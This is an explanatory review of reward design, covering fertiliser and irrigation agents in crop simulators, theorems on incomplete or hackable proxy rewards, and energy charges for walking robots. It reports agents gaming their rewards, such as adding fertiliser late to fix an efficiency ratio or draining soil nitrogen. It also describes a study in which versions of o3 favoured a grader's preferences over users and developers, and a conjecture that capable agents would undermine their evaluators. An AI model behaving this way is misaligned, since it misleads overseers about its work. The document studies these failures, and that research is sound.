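efficiency = nitrogen in the harvested grain ÷ nitrogen supplied

The supply includes fertiliser, seed and nitrogen deposited from the air. A low ratio means much of the nitrogen did not end up in the grain. A very high ratio is also a problem. If 160 kg goes in and the grain removes 171 kg, the ratio is 1.07, and the other 11 kg came from the soil's reserves. A farmer who repeats this every year gradually exhausts the soil, which agronomists call soil mining. The expert panel recommends a ratio between 0.5 and 0.9.

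The agent received its main reward at harvest:

reward = efficiency score × surplus score + yield score (only if the first two scores are both 1)

The efficiency score is 1 inside the recommended range and falls gradually outside it. The surplus score is 1 for a surplus of 0 to 40 kg and falls to 0 at 140 kg. The yield score runs from 0 to about 1. More grain therefore adds no reward until the nitrogen is in balance.

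Agents in early experiments got around this by withholding fertiliser to raise the efficiency, then fertilising just before harvest. A late dose hardly helps the wheat, but it counts as supply, so it can bring an efficiency that is too high back into the recommended range and turn a deficit into an acceptable surplus.

Baja and colleagues responded by limiting the agent to four fertiliser applications a season, all between crop emergence and flowering. During training, the penalty for breaking these limits grew for as long as the agent broke them. The final agent obeyed both limits, and the cap on applications also restricted trips across the field, which the reward had not priced.

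Baja and colleagues then compared this reward with three older kinds in the same simulator. These are medians over 39 years of Dutch weather:

| Reward or practice | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Grain (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Efficiency | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency target | 190 | 9.43 | 27 | 0.87 | 43 | 1,440 |
| CropGym price, β = 10 | 210 | 9.61 | 50 | 0.79 | 48 | 1,460 |
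| Leaching charge | 140 | 9.05 | −11 | 1.07 | 35 | 1,390 |
| Market prices | 290 | 9.93 | 120 | 0.61 | 46 | 1,490 |
| Standard practice | 220 | 9.61 | 53 | 0.78 | 45 | 1,490 |

The agent whose reward used market prices applied 70 kg more nitrogen than standard practice for the same profit. That reward priced a kilogram of nitrogen at only 1.1 kg of wheat, so the penalty for applying more was small.

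The leaching penalty, with weights taken from Tao and colleagues, reduced losses the most, but the agent achieved this by depleting soil nitrogen. The reward penalised fertiliser use and nitrate leaching, but not the use of nitrogen already in the ground.

The same kind of growing penalty was also supposed to keep efficiency and surplus within the target ranges for the three agents with older rewards. This failed because the network meant to predict violations predicted them badly. The printed formulas for these two constraints also appear reversed, since they penalise the agent for being inside the target range. If the software contained the same mistake, it would help explain the failure.

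The efficiency target halved the nitrogen surplus compared with standard practice and cost the farm only about €10 a hectare in a year-by-year comparison. But the nitrogen lost to water and air hardly changed, and that small change could be due to chance. Much of the surplus in this simulator ends up in straw and leaves, so reducing it does not reliably reduce pollution. The agent also depleted the soil's nitrogen in 10 of the 39 years, which standard practice never did.

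A stronger optimiser would go to the edge of the target range. Baja and colleagues calculated the best plan for each year with the weather known in advance. The median surplus was 39.9 kg in every soil they tried, just inside the limit of 40. A designer who sets a range should expect a capable agent to end up at whichever edge yields more grain.

### Rewards based on plant stress

In *NDRL*, Xu and He (2025) argue that charging directly for water and fertiliser ignores whether the plants need them. Their reward for simulated cotton in Xinjiang, China, is the yield plus a bonus or penalty that depends on plant stress. A larger-than-average dose earns a bonus if the plants lack water or nitrogen and a penalty if they don't. The penalty is the same however far the dose is above average.

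As printed, the rule gives a larger-than-average dose both the bonus and the penalty if the plants lack water but have enough nitrogen, or the reverse. These cancel out, so the stress signal has no effect when the agent most needs to distinguish water from nitrogen.

Xu and He also subtracted 5,370 points when the season's total reached 537 mm of water or 250 kg of nitrogen, the amounts used in a real field trial. The 2023 policy stayed within both limits. In 2024, the policy saved 49 mm of water and raised the simulated yield from 7,414 to 7,913 kg per hectare, but it used 264 kg of nitrogen, which was over the limit. This may have happened because only one of the method's two agents receives the penalty. That agent sets a rough plan, and the other adjusts each dose by up to 20 kg.

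### Paying for measurements

Information is an input too. A farmer who wants to know how much nitrogen is in the soil has to take samples and send them to a laboratory, but most simulators give such figures to the agent for nothing. Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, let an agent choose each week which measurements to take and charged for them in kilograms of wheat:

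reward = growth in grain − 2 × nitrogen applied − 10 per fertilising trip − cost of measurements

They also offered the agent a useless measurement, a random number unrelated to the crop. The table shows how often the agent took some of the measurements in a 47-week season:

| Cost of each measurement | Leaf area | Soil nitrogen | Random number | Grain (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 23.9 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 7.86 |
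| 10 for any | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.59 |
| Realistic, 5 to 25 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.46 |
| 60 for any | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.63 |

When measuring was free, the agent read the random number in exactly half the weeks on average, as one would expect if it were indifferent. At the realistic prices, its measurements would have cost about 2,020 kg of wheat a season. The agent that had to pay those prices spent about 77 kg and harvested only 400 kg less. At 60 per measurement, the agent nearly stopped measuring and its harvests became very unreliable.

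The agents were also limited to 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare, in line with Dutch rules. All of them learned to use the full 200 kg, including those that wasted much of it by fertilising at the wrong times. The price of nitrogen was too low to keep them below the cap.

### Doing nothing, and trying it in a real orchard

Charging for inputs can also lead an agent to give up, as Tao and colleagues' agents did when they had limited information. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on three crop simulators. The reward was usually yield minus the cost of inputs. One version of the model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and the other answered directly.

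The version without reasoning stayed stuck near applying nothing in two tests with this reward, one with unusual weather and one with different crop varieties, but the version with reasoning did not. In the weather test, the version with reasoning beat a conventional neural network by the equivalent of 1.2 to 3.5 tonnes of grain per hectare. The two versions did equally well on a crop-rotation task where the reward was revenue with no charge for inputs. This fits the idea that the charge causes the version without reasoning to get stuck, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

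Gui and colleagues also state the objective in the model's instructions. With reasoning, a model they trained only on yield could pursue objectives it had not been trained on. Tao and colleagues' small network, by contrast, had to be retrained to account for the cost of nitrogen.

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators. One exception is *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023), which tested an irrigation system called DRLIC on a small plot of almond trees for 15 days. DRLIC's reward encouraged saving water while keeping the trees healthy, and a separate safety mechanism guarded against bad decisions in unfamiliar conditions. The system used 9.52% less water than a controller based on estimated evaporation, without harming the trees. The trial was too short to measure the effect on a harvest.

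### What each repair fixes and what it can distort

The right fix depends on what the designer knows. A price requires an estimate of the harm from one more kilogram, and a cap requires an estimate of how much is safe in total. An efficiency target requires neither estimate, but it needs a range with sensible upper and lower limits.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Doses far beyond what the crop can use | Pollution stays free, and so do extra trips unless they have a price |
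| Higher price for pollution | Some of the damage to others | The charge is the same for well-timed and badly timed doses |
| Leaching charge | Nitrogen lost to water | The agent may drain the soil's reserves |
| Penalty above a threshold | Very large totals | Above the threshold, a few heavy doses cost less than many light ones |
| Cap with a large penalty | Most use above the limit | The agent may use the whole allowance, and it still takes small risks |
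| Efficiency target | Both large surpluses and soil mining, in most years | The agent may add fertiliser just to correct the ratio |
| Stress-based reward | Heavy doses when plants lack nothing | Use that causes no stress may cost too little |
| Charge for measurements | Pointless data collection | The agent may fertilise with too little information |

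## A theorem on objectives that leave things out

The crop researchers usually fixed one omission at a time, and their agents then overused whatever inputs the reward still didn't penalise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked more generally when an agent that keeps raising an incomplete score must eventually leave people worse off.

### The model

The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes. People always prefer more of each attribute, so the true objective, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call utility, rises with every one. The designer can't list everything people value, so the proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

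The attributes compete for limited resources. A constraint function combines them into one number that must stay at or below zero. This number rises with every attribute, so once it reaches zero, an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

The agent changes the world gradually from some starting state. It must respect the constraint, and its proxy reward must eventually approach the highest possible value, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. The results hold for any optimisation algorithm that meets these conditions.

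Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two because these are easier to measure. In their simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Rewarding any other pair of attributes also ended in a loss of utility.

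### Two theorems

Theorem 1 covers the case in which the world settles into a final state. Every unmentioned attribute is then at its minimum.

To prove this, suppose the agent settled while community well-being was still above its minimum. Lowering well-being a little would free some room under the constraint, which the agent could use to raise revenue. The proxy reward would rise, since well-being doesn't count towards it. The agent therefore had not reached the highest proxy reward and would not have settled there.

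Minimising an attribute can be harmless, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Theorem 2 gives the conditions for real damage. For a given level of utility, a state is acceptable if it reaches that level and satisfies the constraint. If the set of acceptable states is compact for every level, however low, then any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to the given level or below, provided that the minimum of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some level, at least one incomplete proxy lets the agent maximise its reward without this guaranteed loss.

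A compact set is closed and bounded, and boundedness is what matters here. It means that nobody can push the world indefinitely in any direction without reaching a state that is impossible or unacceptable. Suppose that utility is the sum of two attributes and the constraint limits the same sum to 20. The agent can then trade one attribute for the other forever at no loss, since 1,020 and −1,000 add up to 20, just as 10 and 10 do. The set is therefore unbounded, and the theorem does not predict disaster. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the set is compact if, roughly, each further unit of the rewarded attribute adds less to utility or requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere, until a further unit is worth almost nothing compared with what it uses up.

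The proof of Theorem 2 uses the same trade as the proof of Theorem 1. A compact set of acceptable states contains one that scores highest on the proxy. From there, the agent can lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a mentioned one, as long as the unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so an agent that keeps approaching the maximum must leave the acceptable set.

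### An example with four attributes

The numbers here are illustrative, but the constraint is the one from the website example, where the squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the proxy reward is the sum of the first two. The world starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and every attribute has a minimum of 0. Suppose the agent raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two equally.

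| State | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete reward is useful up to (5, 5, 5, 5), because the rewarded attributes are scarce at the start. The last step in the table raises the proxy reward by only 0.14 but lowers utility by 1.86. If the world had started at (5, 5, 5, 5), the agent would have done harm from the beginning.

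In this example, no attribute can fall below 0 and the loss is modest. Allowing negative values would not increase the loss, because −3 squared takes up as much room as 3 squared. Theorem 2's unlimited losses require a constraint under which lowering an attribute always frees more room.

### Do nitrogen and water fit the model?

To apply the model to a farm, we can treat whatever the agent leaves unused or unspoiled as an attribute. People value both unspent nitrogen and clean groundwater, but a reward that counts only grain omits both. The action limit determines the minimum amount of unspent nitrogen, because an agent limited to 160 kg per hectare a day for 156 days can use at most 24,960 kg per hectare.

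The maize agents with free water fit the model fairly well, because they used more water and harvested more grain. But if every extra litre had increased the reward, Theorem 1 would predict irrigation at the action limit every day. The Florida agent used only about a fifth of that amount, probably because overwatering wasted nitrogen.

Free nitrogen fits the theorem less well. On the toy field, the grain harvest can't exceed Y(N), the yield at a dose of N kilograms. Each extra kilogram of nitrogen loosens this constraint by its marginal product, which is positive below 200 kg and zero above. Above 200 kg, giving up more of the unmentioned attribute therefore doesn't loosen the constraint, and the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works. The theorem explains the small, cheap increase from 183 to 200 kg but not the ruinous one beyond it, where the agent is indifferent to the dose.

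The theorem would apply again if every extra kilogram added even a little grain, since the agent would then apply the full 24,960 kg.

### Limiting impact and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to prevent the agent from changing anything its reward doesn't mention. With those attributes fixed, every gain in proxy reward is also a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly. But this can rule out any improvement, as in the example, where holding the last two attributes at 7 leaves no room to raise the sum of the first two. It is also hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which methods for limiting an agent's impact try to do.

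The other remedy is to update the reward at regular intervals. Each time, the designer rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the room that increase takes up. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivity is 0.5 for the first two attributes and 0.07 for the others, so the designer rewards the first two. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, so the designer stops the agent. The agent must work slowly enough for people to respond, and it must not interfere with their changes.

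The guarantee also assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it doesn't disturb an attribute more than its proxy reward requires. Without this assumption, the agent might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. An agent that spreads 20,000 kg of fertiliser on the toy field is not efficient, because 200 kg would earn the same reward. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the indifferent agents that wasted the most. In a simulator, though, the designer can check the fertiliser total after a season, add a price and start again without harming a real field.

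Combining the remedies can lead to the best state. In each round, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps the rest fixed. In the example, the state changes from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7) and then to (5, 5, 5, 5), raising utility from 16 to 18 to 20. This method requires an agent that can leave the other attributes unchanged and a designer who knows what people value at each step.

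### Can an imperfect reward be safe?

Including every attribute is not enough if the reward trades them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which people value one attribute twice as much as another and the proxy reverses the weights. Its theorem concerns states that no other feasible state beats on every attribute. If people rate even one such state as catastrophic, some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead the agent there. The theorem doesn't imply that a typical pricing error is catastrophic; the maize agents that paid double for nitrogen, for example, cost their farms very little.

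Skalse and colleagues dropped the assumption of competing resources. They called a proxy hackable if some change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. They proved that if an agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a small range, every proxy is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

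Their cleaning robot, whose proxy gives no reward for the kitchen, illustrates this. The proxy is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, but becomes hackable if the robot can decide by tossing a coin. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, it scores 1 on both, so its proxy reward rises while its true reward falls.

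The proof relies on an agent's expected reward being linear in how often it takes each action in each state. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently at all, an agent that can vary these frequencies in every direction can find two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. This still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues found that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second result, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line.

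This definition of safety is very strict. On the toy field, a nitrogen price that is 1% too high makes the reward hackable, yet it costs the farm less than a tenth of a cent per hectare. A price of zero also makes the reward hackable and can cost the farm thousands of dollars. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two errors. It also counts disagreements over policies the agent would never learn. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

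*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a narrower guarantee. It compares only two policies, the best one under a repaired reward and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired reward is unhackable for that pair. This may be enough for a designer who only wants to know whether the new policy improves on current practice.

Errors in a simulator can cause similar reversals even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that exploitability is practically unavoidable when an agent can choose from a wide range of policies. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies guarantees that a safe imperfect reward exists, but doesn't guarantee the same for models. The maize simulator probably has such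 an error, since extreme doses of nitrogen don't seem to harm its crop.

### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A reward can also include something that should not count. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that credit an agent for reaching a useful intermediate step as if that step were valuable in itself.

The example has three states. The agent earns 0 in the first, loses 1 in the second and earns a large reward in the third, from which it returns to the first. Leaving the first state takes many attempts. If, for example, each attempt succeeds one time in a hundred and the large reward is 100, an agent that keeps moving earns about 0.97 per step on average.

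Now suppose that the designer mistakenly gives the second state a reward of 5 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under this proxy reward, moving on earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the second state earns 5, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that confusing means with ends even slightly has this effect if the large reward is big enough and the first state is slow enough to leave.

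The theorem applies only to this example, but the paper identifies two features that could make other environments vulnerable. The valuable outcome must be hard to repeat, and the intermediate step must be easy to repeat and have little value of its own. The paper cites an agent trained on a learned reward in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward credited it for being there.

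The default reward in gym-DSSAT also rewards a means, nitrogen uptake, instead of the grain itself. But the agent can't postpone the harvest forever to collect uptake rewards, which may be one reason training on this reward reduced the grain yield only slightly. A reward for applying fertiliser would be more dangerous than a price of zero, because the agent would gain from every extra kilogram.

### Measured and unmeasured work

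Economists studied incomplete rewards long before anyone trained these agents. If an employer pays for only some of a worker's tasks, the worker has a reason to neglect the others. A bonus for parts produced, for example, could draw effort away from maintaining the machines. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used a model of this kind to explain, among other things, why employers may pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well.

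In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and its evaluator measures only some of them. They assume that the agent acts as if it were maximising a mixture of the evaluator's score and the designer's true objective. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than it would under the best division, or the same amount in special cases.

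Suppose an evaluator measures only one of two equally valuable qualities. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives equal weight to the score and the true objective. The measured quality then counts twice as much to the agent as the unmeasured one. The agent therefore spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other, and total value is about 5% lower than with an even split. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the agent gives no weight to the unmentioned attributes, so it can drive them to their minimum.

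This model is less suitable for free fertiliser because its budget is fixed. Wang and Huang's agent can put effort into the wrong things, but it can't use more than its budget. The maize agent had no limit on the total fertiliser it could use in a season.

Wang and Huang also consider agents that use many tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that an evaluator needs to check, so the number of relevant qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator that covers five qualities per tool would measure at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100.

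They conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, but their proof doesn't establish this. In the square-root example, extended to many equally valuable qualities, the share of value lost peaks at about 6% when the evaluator covers a third of the qualities. It then shrinks towards zero as coverage falls further, because the agent undervalues nearly all the qualities equally and so divides its effort almost correctly again. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to undermine its evaluator.

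### How much must a designer specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information a reward must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to maximise. They studied rewards that depend only on outcomes and ignore how the agent achieves them. Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

information needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × difficulty of finding a safe outcome

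Attainability is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If it is low, the reward has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible. The second factor is large if safe outcomes are rare among the outcomes an agent might bring about.

The result depends heavily on both numbers. Suppose attainability is one in a million, the required average reward is 0.5 and an agent with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01. The formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. The researchers suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But a long description doesn't make an outcome hard to find, because if one outcome in a hundred were safe, about seven bits would be enough to pick one out.

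The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes in known groups share a value, but the groups are still independent of each other. With fertiliser, however, the values of different amounts are closely related. If 20,000 kg is harmful, so is 19,999 kg, and one roughly correct price covers the whole range.

Under the theorem's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and agents become dangerous as they become competent. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and do nothing. The maize agents, however, were dangerous before they had learned anything, because their random actions added up to tonnes of nitrogen.

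The researchers also prove that even a reward with very little information can improve on an uninformed policy if the agent optimises weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In the four-attribute example, the incomplete reward likewise helps if the agent stops at (5, 5, 5, 5).

### From theorems to trained systems

Most of these theorems describe policies that maximise a fixed reward, or compare every policy an agent could adopt. Training produces one policy after a limited number of steps, and developers can then test it, restrict it or change its reward. A proof that an agent would eventually cause harm doesn't give the probability that training will produce such an agent. Skalse and colleagues make this point about their own result, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

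The maize experiments support this objection. The agents with limited information learned to apply no fertiliser, although using it would have earned more. One of the agents with free water scored lower on its own reward than a policy trained with full prices. However, the objection is only partly reassuring, because the agents that chose extreme nitrogen doses were not successfully maximising their reward either.

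*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that severe failure is still a plausible default for general-purpose AI if optimisation continues. A proxy can avoid such failure if extreme errors in the reward are rarer than extreme successes, but designers can't check this when people's preferences are complex and depend on context. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more cautious view that stronger optimisation doesn't always make a proxy harmful, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The crop studies fit this second view better, since roughly correct prices were enough to prevent the largest overdoses.

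The theorems assume an agent that seeks reward, and experiments can partly test whether trained systems do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs about what a grader preferred, then measured how much their behaviour changed. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. This makes the assumption more realistic for such models, but the test didn't measure how far they would go to raise their score.

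## Walking robots with and without a charge for energy

For a walking robot, the unpriced input is motor effort, rather than nitrogen or water as in the maize field. Leaving motor effort out of the reward affects both how the robot moves and how much energy it uses.

### What a walking reward contains

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated robots to cross obstacle courses with deliberately simple rewards. Their four-legged robot received this reward at every step:

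reward = forward speed + 0.05 × uprightness − 0.01 × sum of squared torques

Torque is the turning force that a motor applies to a joint. Uprightness runs from 1 when the robot is upright to −1 when it is upside down. A two-legged walker had the same torque charge relative to speed. A humanoid had twice that charge and earned a small bonus for every step it stayed on its feet.

These rewards include no term for jumping or crouching. The walker still learned to clear hurdles nearly as tall as its body and to crouch under platforms, because it couldn't move forward otherwise.

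The humanoid has 21 powered joints, and its gait varied widely between training runs with the same settings. Heess and colleagues call some of the results "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Only some of the differences in gait came with differences in performance, which suggests that several ways of moving earned about the same reward. A higher charge for torque might have reduced this variation, but Heess and colleagues kept the charge fixed for each body, so their experiment doesn't show what effect it had.

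### Why learned controllers use full power

Learned controllers often run motors at their limits. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with a result from control theory. Let a be the command to a motor, from −1 (full power backwards) to 1 (full power forwards). Over a very short time, doubling the command doubles its effect on the robot's motion. The value of the command is therefore k × a, where k is what one more unit is worth in the robot's current state, including its effect on later rewards. If c(a) is the charge for the command, the robot should choose a to maximise:

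k × a − c(a), with a between −1 and 1

With no charge for energy, this is a straight line, so it is highest at one end. The best command is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative. If k is zero, every command is equally good. Engineers call switching between the two extremes bang-bang control.

Suppose k is 0.6. With no charge, half power scores 0.3 and full power scores 0.6, so full power is best. With a charge of a², the score becomes 0.6a − a², and the best command moves inside the range to a = 0.3, where the slope, 0.6 − 2a, is zero. The score there is 0.09, compared with −0.4 at full power.

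| Value of one more unit (k) | Best command, no charge | Best command, charge of \|a\| | Best command, charge of a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A flat price per unit of effort, as in the third column, makes the motor either idle or run at full power. Unlike fertiliser, motor effort has no diminishing returns within a single instant, so a moderate command is best only if the charge rises faster than the effort. The charge must also be large enough, because with a charge of 0.2a² and k at 0.6, the best command is still full power.

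The derivation assumes continuous time and predictable motion, but the experimental results of Seyde and colleagues are consistent with it. They used four learning methods to train controllers on a standard set of simulated tasks, allowing only the two extreme commands for each motor. These controllers generally did as well as ordinary ones, which could choose any command. The ordinary controllers also came to favour the extremes, especially on walking and running tasks with no charge for effort. In a task that did charge for effort, the controller used full power to swing up a pole and almost none to balance it.

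Abrupt switching does little harm in a simulator but wears out real motors. Seyde and colleagues got smaller and smoother commands by adding a quadratic charge and a charge for changing the command between steps. But the robots became only slightly more robust to faulty sensors, and the four-legged one scored lower on its original reward.

### How an energy charge changes the gait

A charge on torque makes a robot pay for pushing against a joint that doesn't move. A charge on mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by the speed of the joint, covers only effort that produces or resists movement. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, used power. Their reward for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, was:

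reward = 20 × target speed − 20 × error in forward speed − 0.04 × power − penalties for drifting sideways or turning

The first term is a bonus for staying up. Fu and colleagues trained one policy in simulation for each of three target speeds, without prescribing a gait, and each learned a different one. The table compares the energy they used with that of a hand-designed controller that used the same type of gait but didn't directly minimise energy:

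| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all feet off the ground about half the time | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The gaits carried over to the real robot. Horses and sheep change gait in a similar order as they speed up, and biomechanists have long explained these changes by the energy they save.

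Without the energy charge, every policy made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy and can burn out real motors. The charge that prevented this was small. If the energy figures are in joules, it took away 6% of the robot's reward for moving when it walked, 8% when it trotted and 18% when it bounced. A small charge can be enough because many gaits reach the target speed and the charge breaks the tie between them, as on the toy field.

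The energy charge was not enough by itself to produce a stable gait. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot with the charge on perfectly flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground, all ten runs produced unstable gaits.

Researchers also disagree about how a charge for energy should treat braking. In the formula that Fu and colleagues print, a braking joint reduces the charge, as if the motor recovered the energy. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, charge for braking because their robot's motors don't recover energy. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) charges only for energy that the motors add, on the grounds that a charge for braking would also discourage movements that stabilise the robot.

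### A stricter test on rough ground

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested the energy charge more carefully. They trained a newer four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on simulated stairs, slopes and rubble, and removed one part of the method at a time. The full method rewards the robot for following speed commands, charges it for mechanical power and sets limits on quantities including torque, joint speed and body tilt. If the robot exceeds a limit, it loses part of the reward for that step and every later step, as if the run might have ended there.

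The table shows averages over 12 training runs, except for the version with penalties, which had three. Cost of transport is energy divided by the robot's weight and the distance it travels. The terrain level measures how difficult the ground became during training.

| Version | Cost of transport on flat ground | Terrain level | Steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy charge and limits | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
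| Limits, no energy charge | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| Energy charge, no limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Energy charge, penalties instead of limits | 0.34 | 3.01 | 1.9% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

The robot bounded without the energy charge, but trotted and used 76% less energy with it. Some of the extra energy earned reward, since the bounding robot followed commands slightly better and reached harder terrain. But it also lifted its feet high on flat ground, where there was nothing to step over. The trotting robot raised its feet about 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground.

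On the real robot, the charge improved reliability as well as efficiency. Both versions completed all five trials on flat ground, where the trot used about half as much energy as the bound. On a course with two platforms and a downward ramp, the trotting robot succeeded in four of five trials and the bounding robot in none. The bounding robot spent about a quarter of the time with no feet on the ground, so small timing errors destabilised it. When Kordos and colleagues delayed commands by 20 milliseconds in simulation, the bounding robot's speed error almost tripled, from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the trotting robot's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

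The robot still needed the limits when it was charged for energy. Without them, it exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and used more energy than the version that had limits but no energy charge. It would apparently have scored higher on its own reward by trotting, so training must have settled on a poor strategy. Ordinary penalties worked less well than the limits. Kordos and colleagues tried three penalty sizes, and only one produced a stable trot. That version still exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often as the full method.

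### When standing still pays

The reward that Fu and colleagues used shows how a high energy price can stop a robot from walking. A robot that stands still loses 20 × target speed for its speed error and gains the same amount for staying up, so it earns zero. If it moves straight ahead at speed v, up to the target, and uses E joules per metre, it earns:

v × (20 − price × E)

At 30.7 joules per metre, walking earns more reward than standing still as long as the price of energy is below about 0.65, which is 16 times the price Fu and colleagues used. For the bounce, the threshold is only about 0.22. At a higher price, a robot might learn a more efficient gait instead of standing still, but at some price standing still becomes the best policy.

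Liang and colleagues compared different weights on an energy reward for a simulated Unitree Go1. They wanted one policy for all speeds, and they argue that a fixed penalty per unit of power suits only a narrow range of speeds. They instead gave the robot a reward between 0 and 1 that depended on energy used per distance, and multiplied it by a weight. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed. With a weight of 1, it changed from walking to trotting as it sped up, and at the highest speeds all four feet briefly left the ground as it trotted. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 m/s.

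The reward's structure probably explains the threshold. Following a speed command perfectly earns 1 point, plus the weight times the energy reward. Standing still earns almost nothing for speed when the command is high, but it may earn the full energy reward, though the printed formula divides zero by zero in this case. With a weight of 1, standing still can't earn more than moving at the right speed. With a weight of 1.5, it earns more if the energy reward for moving is below one third, and this cutoff is higher if fast movement also incurs the robot's safety penalties.

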